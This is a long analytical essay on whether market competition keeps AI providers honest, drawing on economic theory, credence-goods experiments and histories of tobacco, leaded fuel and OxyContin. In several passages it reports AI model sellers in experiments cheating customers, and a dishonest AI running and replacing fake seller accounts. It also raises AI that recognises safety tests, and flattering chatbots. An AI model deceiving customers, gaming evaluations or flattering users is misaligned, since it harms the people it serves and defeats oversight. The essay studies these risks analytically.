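Each provider commits to how its AI will behave, and the user then makes the best use of the available AIs. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own AI. They prove three main results.

The first applies if a perfectly aligned AI could tell the user enough to find her best action. In every equilibrium, her utility is then at most 2ε lower than it would be with that AI. If any one provider switched to behaving like the perfectly aligned AI, the user would learn her best action and take it. In equilibrium no provider gains from switching, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities wouldn't rise. That average matches the user's utility to within ε, so she could gain at most 2ε from the switch.

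The second result is for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the option that looks best to her. A perfectly aligned AI would only have to teach her roughly how good each option is, but the guarantee is somewhat weaker. The third result most resembles how a business buys software. The user evaluates all the AIs and then deals only with the one that serves her best. The convex-hull condition alone then brings her within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

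Consulting several biased advisers works only if the advisers also respond to one another. Suppose a judge knows that two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no further information would convict. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. In equilibrium, when each lawyer takes the other into account, the judge always reaches the right verdict.

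Collina and colleagues also tested whether a good weighted average is likely to exist. For 1,000 moral scenarios, they used GPT-4.1-mini's ratings under one prompt as the user's utility, and its ratings under 100 rewordings of that prompt as the biased AIs. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. The reduction was about 71% for films, where they used real viewers' average ratings as the user's utility. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second provider usually helped a lot.

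These experiments are encouraging evidence for the condition but much weaker evidence about real markets. The researchers chose the weights to fit the user's ratings, which shows that a good average exists but not that competition would lead companies to it. In the moral scenarios, the same model also played the user and the AIs, so the test could not detect a bias that the model has but people don't.

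### A bias that every provider shares

Such a bias is the main threat to the argument. Write each AI's utility as Uᵢ = u + B + dᵢ, where B is a bias they all have and dᵢ is the bias peculiar to one of them. Any weighted average is then

u + B + Σ wᵢdᵢ

The individual biases can cancel, but B stays the same no matter how many providers join the market. Only a provider with the opposite bias could offset it. Suppose the best treatment in the doctor's case is exercise, which no drug company sells. Every model gets a bonus for some drug but not for exercise, so even the average favors writing a prescription. Flattery could work the same way if every chatbot company earns more when users feel pleased with themselves.

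Collina and colleagues show that the condition is likely to hold if there are many providers who all aim at the user's utility and miss it by independent errors that average out to zero. Their formula gives a sufficient number of providers, which is 415 for ten actions, ten states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Far fewer may be enough if some weighted average happens to fit well, as in the experiments. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and they train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

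The user also has to be a good judge. To choose the best single AI, she must estimate how well each would serve her over the whole range of cases she will face. A hospital could do this for diagnoses that later tests can check. If it instead scored the AIs by how satisfied patients felt on the day, providers would compete to produce that satisfaction. When the user consults several AIs at once, she must know how each tends to behave and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylized and that these are strong assumptions. Their theorems don't require a trustworthy provider, but they still rely on the market objection's first premise, that customers can tell how well the AI is serving them.

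The providers are also unusual in that they care about what the user does, such as which drug she prescribes, and earn nothing from being chosen. The results are therefore about competition to influence users, which works alongside the fear of losing customers that Klein and Leffler described.

### Who pays for safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers companies that do care about revenue. One provider supplies a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. These accidents cost the agencies money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training, and each agency negotiates with the provider over the fee for using the model.

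A deployer's accident costs per unit sold are b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety training data behind its model, b is how much accidents cost and β is how quickly training reduces them. If data costs λ per unit, the deployer wants

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here A is how much the deployer's profit falls when its own unit costs rise. The corresponding figure for the whole industry is smaller. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the agency's profit, but they are not new to the industry. Competing deployers therefore want more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit.

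The difference can be large. With m deployers, and a number γ between 0 and 1 for how similar their products are, A exceeds the industry's figure by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

For five deployers with γ = 0.5, this is 2.33. If β is 1, the deployers want about 53% more safety training than the industry would choose if it acted as one firm.

This supports the market objection, but maximum industry profit is a low standard. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would be best for firms and consumers together, leaving aside any direct harm to consumers from accidents. With the same numbers, competing deployers invest about 3% less than that. They invest more only when there are many of them or their products are very similar. More competition doesn't always increase safety, because as the number of deployers rises, each earns less from its sales and so wants less safety training.

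The provider's incentives are weaker because its safety training benefits every deployer, but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose that deployers pay a subscription, that the provider can bargain for half of the gains, and that its data is only moderately useful for the deployers' own tasks (a transferability of 0.5, in Tsoy's terms). If the deployers also do some training of their own, the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The deployers would collectively be better off paying it to do more, but nobody arranges this because each deployer negotiates separately.

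In this case, the deployers make up the shortfall with their own training, so customers don't necessarily get a less safe product. The main loss is that each deployer pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider does all the training itself, nobody makes up the shortfall, and the provider's weaker incentives can leave the product less safe.

A regulator could increase investment by raising fines, subsidizing training or requiring a minimum level of safety, though strict rules might drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using AI. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce such rules perfectly.

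The model covers errors that do limited damage and become rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also depends on accidents costing the deployers something. If nobody traces a certain kind of bad advice to the chatbot, b is zero for that advice, and neither the travel agencies nor the provider earns anything by preventing it.

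## When buyers cannot judge what they received

Reputation disciplines a company only if customers find out in time what they bought, as the market objection's first premise assumes. If customers can't tell good products from bad ones when they buy, the good products may disappear from the market before any company builds a reputation.

### How bad products drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this could happen with used cars. The owner knows whether the car is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't.

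Suppose that cars are worth anything from nothing to £20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and that buyers would value any given car at one and a half times as much. If everyone could see a car's quality, every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers see only that a car is for sale. At a price of £10,000, the only owners who sell are those whose cars are worth less than that to them. These cars are worth £5,000 on average to their owners and £7,500 to buyers, so nobody pays £10,000. If the price falls to £7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car still on offer is worth only £5,625 to a buyer. At any price p, it is worth

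1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

This is always less than p, so no cars sell. People miss out on an average gain of £5,000 per sale.

The market doesn't always collapse completely. If the worst car were worth £5,000 to its owner instead of nothing, cars worth up to £15,000 could sell, and only the best third would stay off the market.

In Akerlof's model, buyers stay away because they know how bad the average car is. If customers overestimate the average AI product, they will keep buying, so no fall in sales will reveal the problem. Akerlof's result also depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. He found that if both sides have the same imperfect estimate of each car's quality, cars sell as usual. An AI provider may know no more about a subtle fault than its customers do. Hidden quality then wouldn't drive good products out, but customers still couldn't tell which ones to favour.

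### Goods that stay hard to judge

The buyer of a used car finds out sooner or later whether it is a lemon, but the buyer of a credence good may never find out. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Under the definition in a 2006 survey by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, customers can see how things turned out but can't judge whether they got what they needed. (Some economists also use the term for qualities that buyers can't observe at all, such as whether a tuna boat avoided harming dolphins.)

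*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways a garage can cheat a driver. In overtreatment, the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs. In undertreatment, he does too little and the car still doesn't work. In overcharging, he does the right repair but bills for more. An AI coding service would overtreat if it rewrote a whole program to fix one line, and an AI legal assistant would undertreat if it skimmed a contract that needed close reading. A provider would overcharge if it billed for its best model while running a cheaper one.

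Drivers usually notice when a repair doesn't fix the problem, but a car that got unnecessary repairs still runs well, so its owner has no reason to complain. Dulleck and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

Code is one of the easiest AI services to check, because a programmer can run it. But a security hole or a clumsy design may go unnoticed for years in code that passes every test. Legal and medical advice are harder to check. Someone who loses a court case can't replay it with different advice. People recover from most minor illnesses whatever they do, so a patient may be grateful for useless advice. A specialist could often spot the mistake, but would charge for it. Long-range planning is harder still. If an AI recommends a twenty-year investment plan, the results arrive late and depend on much besides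 the plan. Nobody sees what a different plan would have achieved, and experts may still disagree afterwards about whether the plan was good. Christiano's scenario is mainly about long-range decisions like this one.

More capable experts aren't necessarily more honest. *Doing Less for More* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which improving an expert's ability to diagnose problems can increase deliberate undertreatment, even though customers can search for another expert. A more ethical market can also make cheating more tempting, because customers become more willing to accept what experts tell them.

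### Which safeguards worked in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested several safeguards in an experiment with 936 students. In each group, four students played sellers and four played customers for 16 rounds. Customers were equally likely to have a minor or a major problem, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and solved both. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

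In some groups, sellers had to solve the problem (liability). In others, they had to charge for the treatment they had actually given (verifiability). Some customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), and some could compare all four sellers' prices and choose one (competition). The table gives the share of possible gains from trade that each market achieved, after subtracting what people could have earned by staying out.

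| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Without either rule, competition lowered prices and persuaded more customers to trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient. Customers with a major problem got the cheap treatment 73% of the time, compared with 53% without competition, though that difference could be due to chance. Prices help explain this. Sellers competed on what customers could compare, and the average price of thorough treatment in accepted offers was 5.73 points. That was less than it cost to provide, so sellers lost money by treating a major problem honestly.

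When sellers were liable, competition did raise customers' average earnings, from 2.1 to 4.6 points a round, because sellers could no longer save money by leaving the problem unsolved. Dulleck and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran on experience goods, in which reputation improved efficiency and competition improved it further. Markets seem to have much more trouble with credence goods.

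Economic theory had predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A seller could charge 6 points for the cheap treatment and 10 for the thorough one, earning 4 either way, and customers could see that she had no reason to cheat. Hardly any sellers set prices like this.

In some ways, the experiment made it harder for markets to work than real life does, because customers couldn't read reviews and everyone knew which round was the last. But customers learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, and people who take legal or financial advice often don't find out. Even with no safeguards, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

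### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a single round of a similar game with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the seller. When the same model also played the customers, every customer bought if sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. Without liability, prices were too high for customers who expected sellers to cheat.

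Erlei also varied the AI sellers' objective. When he told them to maximize their own earnings, they gave the cheap treatment and charged for the thorough one. When he told them to care about fairness or both sides' total earnings, they mostly treated customers honestly if there were no special rules. This didn't increase trade, because customers couldn't see the objective.

In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective, and human customers then picked a seller. With neither liability nor verifiability, the groups earned 52% of the maximum when the objectives were secret and 74% when customers could see them. Without any trade, they would have earned about 27%. The share of customers who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53% when the objectives were secret to 11% when they were visible.

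Erlei's study is some of the best evidence for the market objection, since customers who knew an AI's goal rewarded sellers who had given it a decent one. But Erlei wrote the objectives himself and ensured the disclosures were true. A real provider can publish the goal it intended, but customers would still have to find out whether training had produced an AI that pursues it.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both customers and sellers. In single rounds without either rule, customers bought only from sellers told to maximize total earnings, and those sellers set prices so low that they lost money. Over 16 rounds, competition reduced prices and most customers began to buy, but the cheating continued. Without reputation or either rule, sellers with no stated objective and those told to maximize their own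 earnings planned to undertreat almost every major problem. Sellers told to be fair planned to undertreat 2% of major problems, and those told to maximize total earnings planned to undertreat 6%. Students in the 2011 experiment had undertreated 73% under the same conditions.

The customers focused mainly on prices and did little to punish dishonesty. Letting them recognize sellers helped when sellers had no stated objective. When sellers were self-interested, customers who could recognize them earned about a third as much as customers who could not, and less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. The market therefore kept operating without correcting the fault.

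These results depend partly on the instructions. Even the sellers with no stated objective had been told to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged them to treat the exercise as a contest. The sellers also knew they were cheating, whereas an AI that pursues a proxy might deceive the firm selling it as well as the buyers.

### Warranties, brands and reviews

Akerlof described several ways markets deal with hidden quality, starting with guarantees. A warranty gives the seller a reason to care about quality, much as liability does. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warranties in a simulated online market where GPT-4o played buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product and $6 from passing off a low-quality product as a good one. They could attach a warranty backed by an $8 deposit, which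 they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the description. With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 sales per run were fraudulent, about 13% of the total. When sellers could also offer warranties, the number fell to 14.0, about 3%, and total sales rose.

The protection nearly disappeared when a price war put sellers under pressure, although Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times. It also requires buyers to discover that they were cheated. Cheating adds $2 to the seller's profit, so an $8 deposit makes honesty the better choice only if buyers challenge at least a quarter of the fraudulent sales. If they challenged only one in a hundred, the deposit would have to be $200. For a credence good, a company may be unable to offer a large enough warranty, and a court may be unable to tell whether the customer has a valid claim.

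A brand gives customers a way to retaliate, but only if they notice poor quality soon enough. Customers may also trust a chatbot to interpret blood tests because it writes good birthday messages. That trust is reasonable if the company takes equal care with both, but a company that wanted to save money would cut quality where customers were least likely to notice.

Reviews pool the experience of many customers, and some evidence suggests that they help even with credence goods. Erlei cites a field experiment by Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, while letting them diagnose the problem themselves did not. But reviews work only if reviewers can recognize bad service and sellers cannot escape a bad record by changing their names.

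*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest AI ran several of the twelve sellers' accounts. When an account's rating fell too low, the AI replaced it with a new one. As the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to nine, sales fell by about 40%, much as Akerlof would have predicted. The AI buyers didn't consistently use the large difference in ratings between honest and dishonest accounts, but they still avoided most of the fraud, spending only 10% to 17% of their money with the nine dishonest accounts. Telling the buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating reduced that share further. These buyers learned a car's true quality as soon as they bought it, so their reviews were far more informative than most reviews of medical advice could be.

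### Certifiers and expert buyers

If buyers can't judge quality, they can rely on someone who can. Akerlof gives the example of licences for doctors and lawyers. An independent laboratory could similarly test AI systems and publish the results, but the reliability of those results would depend on the laboratory's own incentives.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which suggests they were lenient to keep business. The drivers knew what they were getting and wanted it, while other people breathed the pollution. Garages in competitive areas may differ in other ways, so the data don't prove that competition caused the leniency. An AI company that can choose its own auditor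 has the same reason as the drivers to look for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008. Certifiers have better incentives if they are chosen and paid by the people who rely on their certificates, or assigned by a regulator.

The product may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that detected when the cars were being tested and changed how they ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating of this kind. An AI system that could recognize a safety test would create the same problem, even if nobody at the company intended it.

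Large companies can often judge AI better than individuals can. A law firm, for instance, can have its partners check a sample of an assistant's work. Such checks also protect less expert customers if the provider sells everyone the same model. But a provider that can tell its customers apart may take care only with those who would notice. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

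Other tests need past cases with known results. A bank can test an AI on last year's loan applications, though it knows the results only for the loans it granted. It has no such cases for testing advice on how to reorganize its whole business over the next twenty years.

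## Products whose harms took decades to surface

The market objection depends on customers discovering a fault in time to act on it. Tobacco, leaded fuel and prescription opioids sold well for years after researchers or officials had evidence of serious harm. Other dangerous products have left the market within weeks.

### Tobacco

Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so it became common long after smoking did. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, two surgeons linked the disease to smoking in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm and had convinced them that they would do better to fund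 science than to shun it. The committee paid for work that cast doubt on the link and reassured smokers.

Some smokers reacted to the early findings. US consumption dipped in 1953 and 1954, and companies competed for customers who wanted a safer product by selling filter cigarettes and later ones with lower tar ratings. But the official ratings were only a proxy for safety, because they came from machines that smoked every cigarette the same way. People drew harder on low-tar cigarettes, or covered the air holes with their fingers, and took in much more tar than the ratings implied.

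Whistleblowers and lawsuits later exposed tobacco companies' own documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts how these documents showed that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive, and hid both facts. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a large company based in Britain, which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labelling didn't work and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules.

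Cigarette consumption per adult began a long decline after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, though tobacco companies stayed highly profitable. A 1998 legal settlement required three of the industry's research bodies to close.

Much of the correction came from smokers themselves, millions of whom quit. But they were acting on research that the government had publicized, and taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws gave them further reasons to stop. Addiction slowed them down. Rival companies contributed little because nobody knew how to make a safe cigarette.

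### Leaded fuel

Companies began adding lead to motor fuel in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes an early warning at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, where workers exposed to the additive fell ill. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five died. Production resumed after a brief pause.

The makers of leaded petrol argued that it was dangerous only in factories. For about forty years they also funded most of the research on the question, much of it by Robert Kehoe, a physician who maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless. Meanwhile sales grew. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* puts the lead content of US petrol before 1970 at about 2.2 grams a gallon, and consumption in 1970 at 89 billion gallons. That is nearly a kilogram of lead per American that year.

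Lead damages children's intelligence and attention at doses too small to make them visibly ill. A doctor examining one child could not have traced a poor memory to leaded petrol. Comparing children was also difficult, because almost all of them had been breathing the same fumes. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a US survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, which is above the 3.5 at which American health officials now intervene.

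Regulators did nearly all of the correcting, using evidence from independent scientists. From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) includes the catalytic converter requirements of 1975 among the decisions that mattered. Converters reduce smog, but lead ruins them, so part of the early progress on lead was a by-product of rules about a different pollutant. Some drivers illegally put leaded fuel in cars built for unleaded because leaded was cheaper.

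The US had phased lead out of car fuel by 1996. *Sunset for Leaded Aviation Gasoline?* reports that the phase-out cut lead air emissions by 98% from their 1970 level. The average lead level in children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 1.2 by the early 2010s, though bans on lead in house paint, plumbing and food cans also helped.

Earlier evidence of harm might not have changed what drivers bought, because leaded fuel did what they wanted and most of the harm fell on other people. Leaded fuel therefore violated the objection's fifth premise as well as its first, and the delay alone cannot explain why the market failed.

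### Prescription opioids

In January 1996 the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved a label stating that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely. But anyone who crushed a tablet could get most of the dose at once. *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion*, a 2003 report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the sales figures.

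| Year | US sales (millions) | Prescriptions (millions) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $45 | 0.3 | Launch |
| 1997 | $125 | 0.9 | |
| 1998 | $286 | 1.9 | |
| 1999 | $555 | 3.5 | |
| 2000 | $982 | 5.9 | Reports of widespread abuse |
| 2001 | $1,355 | 7.2 | FDA adds its strongest warning |
| 2002 | $1,537 | 7.2 | |

*Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018) reports that federal prosecutors concluded Purdue knew of "significant" abuse of OxyContin in the first years after its launch and concealed it. The company had long claimed that it learned of the growing abuse only years later. Purdue also gave doctors videos claiming that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients, a claim the FDA told GAO was unsubstantiated. The company routinely used detailed reports on individual doctors' prescribing for marketing, but did not analyse them for signs of abuse until autumn 2002.

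Officials had much worse information. The main national figures on drug-related emergency visits arrived about a year late and usually didn't identify the brand. They covered 21 metropolitan areas, while the first reports of OxyContin abuse came mostly from rural areas.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses an old paperwork rule to estimate how much harm OxyContin did. In 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) still made doctors prescribe drugs like OxyContin on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the forms and the scrutiny. Purdue's research before the launch recommended promoting the drug only to doctors in other states.

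By 2000, states that didn't require triplicate prescription forms were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as states that did. Overdose deaths had followed similar trends in both groups before OxyContin's launch, but then rose much faster in the states without the forms. Alpert and colleagues estimate that these states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had required the forms when OxyContin arrived.

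Five states make a small comparison group, and state-level figures for Purdue's early marketing were not available. But two checks support the result. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms mostly didn't cover, were nearly identical in both groups. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate forms two years before the launch, and deaths there rose as they did in states that had never used the forms. Doctors in every state could have prescribed a rival painkiller, but having that choice protected patients less than the unpopular forms did.

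In 2007 Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines over misleading marketing, and three executives pleaded guilty. OxyContin's revenue still reached $3.1 billion in 2010. From 2008 to 2018 the company paid its owners, the Sackler family, more than $10 billion, though the family used nearly half of that to pay taxes on the company's behalf, according to Mulvihill (2026) in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*.

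Competition played a part in Purdue's eventual decision to sell a pill that was harder to crush, though not the part the market objection describes. DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, traced the decision through about 80 internal documents. Purdue began seriously pursuing such a pill in 2004, after a court ruled that its patents could not keep out a cheaper generic version. A new formulation might bring new patents. But a consultant from McKinsey, which was advising Purdue, wrote in 2005 that it wouldn't stop the generics unless the FDA required every such pill to resist abuse, meaning that a safer pill would otherwise struggle against cheaper ones. Purdue won its patent case on appeal in 2006 and slowed the work. It replaced the old pill in 2010, as regulators were becoming stricter.

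Documents like these can't rule out that some people at Purdue also cared about safety. But the timing fits the patents and regulations much better than it fits the spread of abuse, which had been public knowledge for a decade.

By then, many users were addicted, and reformulating the pill did not undo that. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that many switched to heroin, and that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

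US prescriptions for all opioids peaked in 2012 at 81.3 per 100 people, as *U.S. Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* shows. They had fallen to 35.4 by 2024, according to CDC's *Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* (2024). Regulators, courts, researchers, journalists and more cautious doctors all contributed to the decline, but nobody has worked out how much each of them achieved. State attorneys general began a joint investigation of Purdue in 2016, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The resulting $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, thirty years after the launch. Purdue's factories now belong to a new company that may not market opioids, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026).

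### Faults that companies corrected quickly

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone went on sale in the United States in August 2016, and some of the batteries caught fire. An official recall of about 1 million phones followed on 15 September. Some replacements caught fire too, and Samsung (2016) stopped making and selling the phone on 10 October. Three days later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of all 1.9 million. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating in the United States, including 13 of burns.

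That is about one report for every 20,000 phones. Smoking kills up to half of smokers who never quit, yet cigarettes are still on sale. The severity of the harm evidently mattered less than how easily people could recognize it. A phone fire happens on a particular day, in front of the phone's owner, and leaves little doubt about what caused the damage. Samsung also sold many other products under the same name, so it had good reason to act before the regulator forced it to.

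The robotaxi company Cruise lost its business almost as fast. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

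Customers had little to do with this, because the injured woman wasn't a passenger and the state intervened before passengers had much chance to stop using Cruise. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, although it had video of the crash. Even when a harm is sudden and easy to trace, the public may still need someone with the power to demand the evidence.

Regulators acted within weeks in both cases. Samsung might well have withdrawn its phone without them, since it had stopped production before the second recall. It's less clear that Cruise would have acted without regulators.

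### The products nobody remembers

Tobacco, leaded fuel and opioids are famous because they did so much damage. Few people write histories of harmful products that customers abandoned within a year, so a collection of disasters can't show how often markets fail. It can refute the claim that markets always correct a fault in time, but not the claim that they usually do. (The estimate of OxyContin's effect doesn't have this problem, because it compares states rather than products.)

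Following every product launched in some period gives a better measure of how often faults appear late. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this for the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice from the FDA. The first such action typically came about four years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn. These drugs had passed a regulator's tests and remained under its supervision, so the study can't show what customers would have achieved alone. It does suggest that faults often emerge some years after launch, but that most don't become disasters lasting thirty years.

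Selection bias can also make markets look better than they are, because histories of disasters leave out products whose harms nobody ever traced to them. Leaded fuel might have been left out too without blood tests on large numbers of children.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI companies can correct a known fault far more quickly than Samsung or Purdue could. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, without customers having to return anything. Most of the delay in correcting AI is therefore likely to come before anyone recognizes the fault. This delay also determines how large a margin a company needs for honesty to be profitable.

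Providers have unusually good means of finding faults. They can keep records of conversations, and they can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Researchers studying OxyContin could make a similar comparison only because state laws happened to differ. But the provider controls the records and decides what to look for in them. Purdue had useful data on its prescribers and used it to increase sales. Conversation logs are also an incomplete record of harm, because they include the advice a user received about a pension but not what later happened to the pension.

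Harms to people's judgment or skills would be much harder to trace. Suppose young lawyers rely on AI for ten years and become worse at spotting weak arguments. The harm would have no particular date. Each lawyer would probably have used several companies' models, and law schools might have changed their teaching in the meantime. If nearly every lawyer used AI, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group, as earlier researchers did when they looked for children without lead in their blood. Researchers could still ask lawyers to work without AI for a week and test them, provided someone had tested similar lawyers ten years earlier.

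Effects on institutions would be even harder to establish. Researchers can't compare a country's legislature and courts with the same institutions in a world without AI. If public debate or lawmaking became worse, people could blame AI, social media, politicians or the economy, and each explanation might be partly right.

Frequent updates also make long-term harms harder to find. By the time researchers finish a study of a model's long-term effects, the provider may have replaced the model several times. The provider can then truthfully say that the study covers an old product, even if the new one has the same fault. Withdrawing a model also would not restore skills that people had already lost.

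In other respects AI is a more favourable case. Harm from bad advice need not take decades to appear, as lung cancer does, and many researchers have been looking for harms from chatbots since the first ones became popular, whereas hardly anyone was looking when cigarettes spread. An assistant that invents court cases is closer to the Galaxy Note 7, because an opposing lawyer can look the cases up the same afternoon. A tutor that gets pupils through their homework while weakening their ability to reason is closer to leaded fuel, because the harm could go unnoticed for years.

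## When exploiting customers' mistakes is profitable

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) reports that ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. Every printer company knows what its ink costs, but in one survey only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. The cost of ink is a shrouded attribute, meaning a price or feature that some buyers overlook and that a seller hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing.

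The market objection's second premise is that what customers choose reflects what is good for them. This would be more likely to hold if rivals pointed out one another's tricks. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that they would, because a manufacturer could win customers by advertising a lower total cost. Gabaix and Laibson show why rivals may not do this.

### Why rivals keep quiet

Hiding a price works only if some buyers are naive. Alert buyers assume a hidden price is high, so if everyone were alert, firms would reveal their prices.

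Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and the hotel charges $20 for parking, which costs it nothing to provide. Half the guests are naive. They compare room prices, forget about parking and pay the $20 when they arrive. The other half expect the charge and take the bus, which costs them $4 in fares and trouble. Parking brings in an average of $10 per guest, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $90.

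Now a rival warns everyone about the parking charge and offers a room with free parking for $100, which is what it costs to provide. Suppose the advertising is free and everyone believes it.

| Guest | Total cost at the hotel with the hidden charge | Total cost at the honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $110 | $100 |
| Informed | $94 | $100 |

Naive guests would save $10 by moving to the honest hotel. But the advertisement has also taught them to take the bus, so they can now stay at the first hotel for $94. The honest hotel has helped its competitor's guests without attracting any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". (In their own version, everyone starts out naive, a room costs $80 and avoiding the charge costs $10. An informed guest then pays $90 at the first hotel, and still doesn't move.)

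More generally, let α be the share of naive customers, q the price of the add-on and e the cost of avoiding it. A firm that hides the charge sells the add-on only to naive customers, so it earns αq per customer. If it reveals the charge, informed customers will pay no more than e, so it can earn e per customer by selling to everyone at that price. It could reveal the charge and keep it at q, but then fewer customers would pay it. Hiding is therefore more profitable if αq > e, or

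α > e/q

In the example, e/q is 4/20, or 20%, and half the guests are naive. Hiding the charge earns $10 per guest and revealing it earns $4. If only a tenth of guests were naive, hiding the charge would earn $2 per guest, and hotels would earn more by advertising parking at $4.

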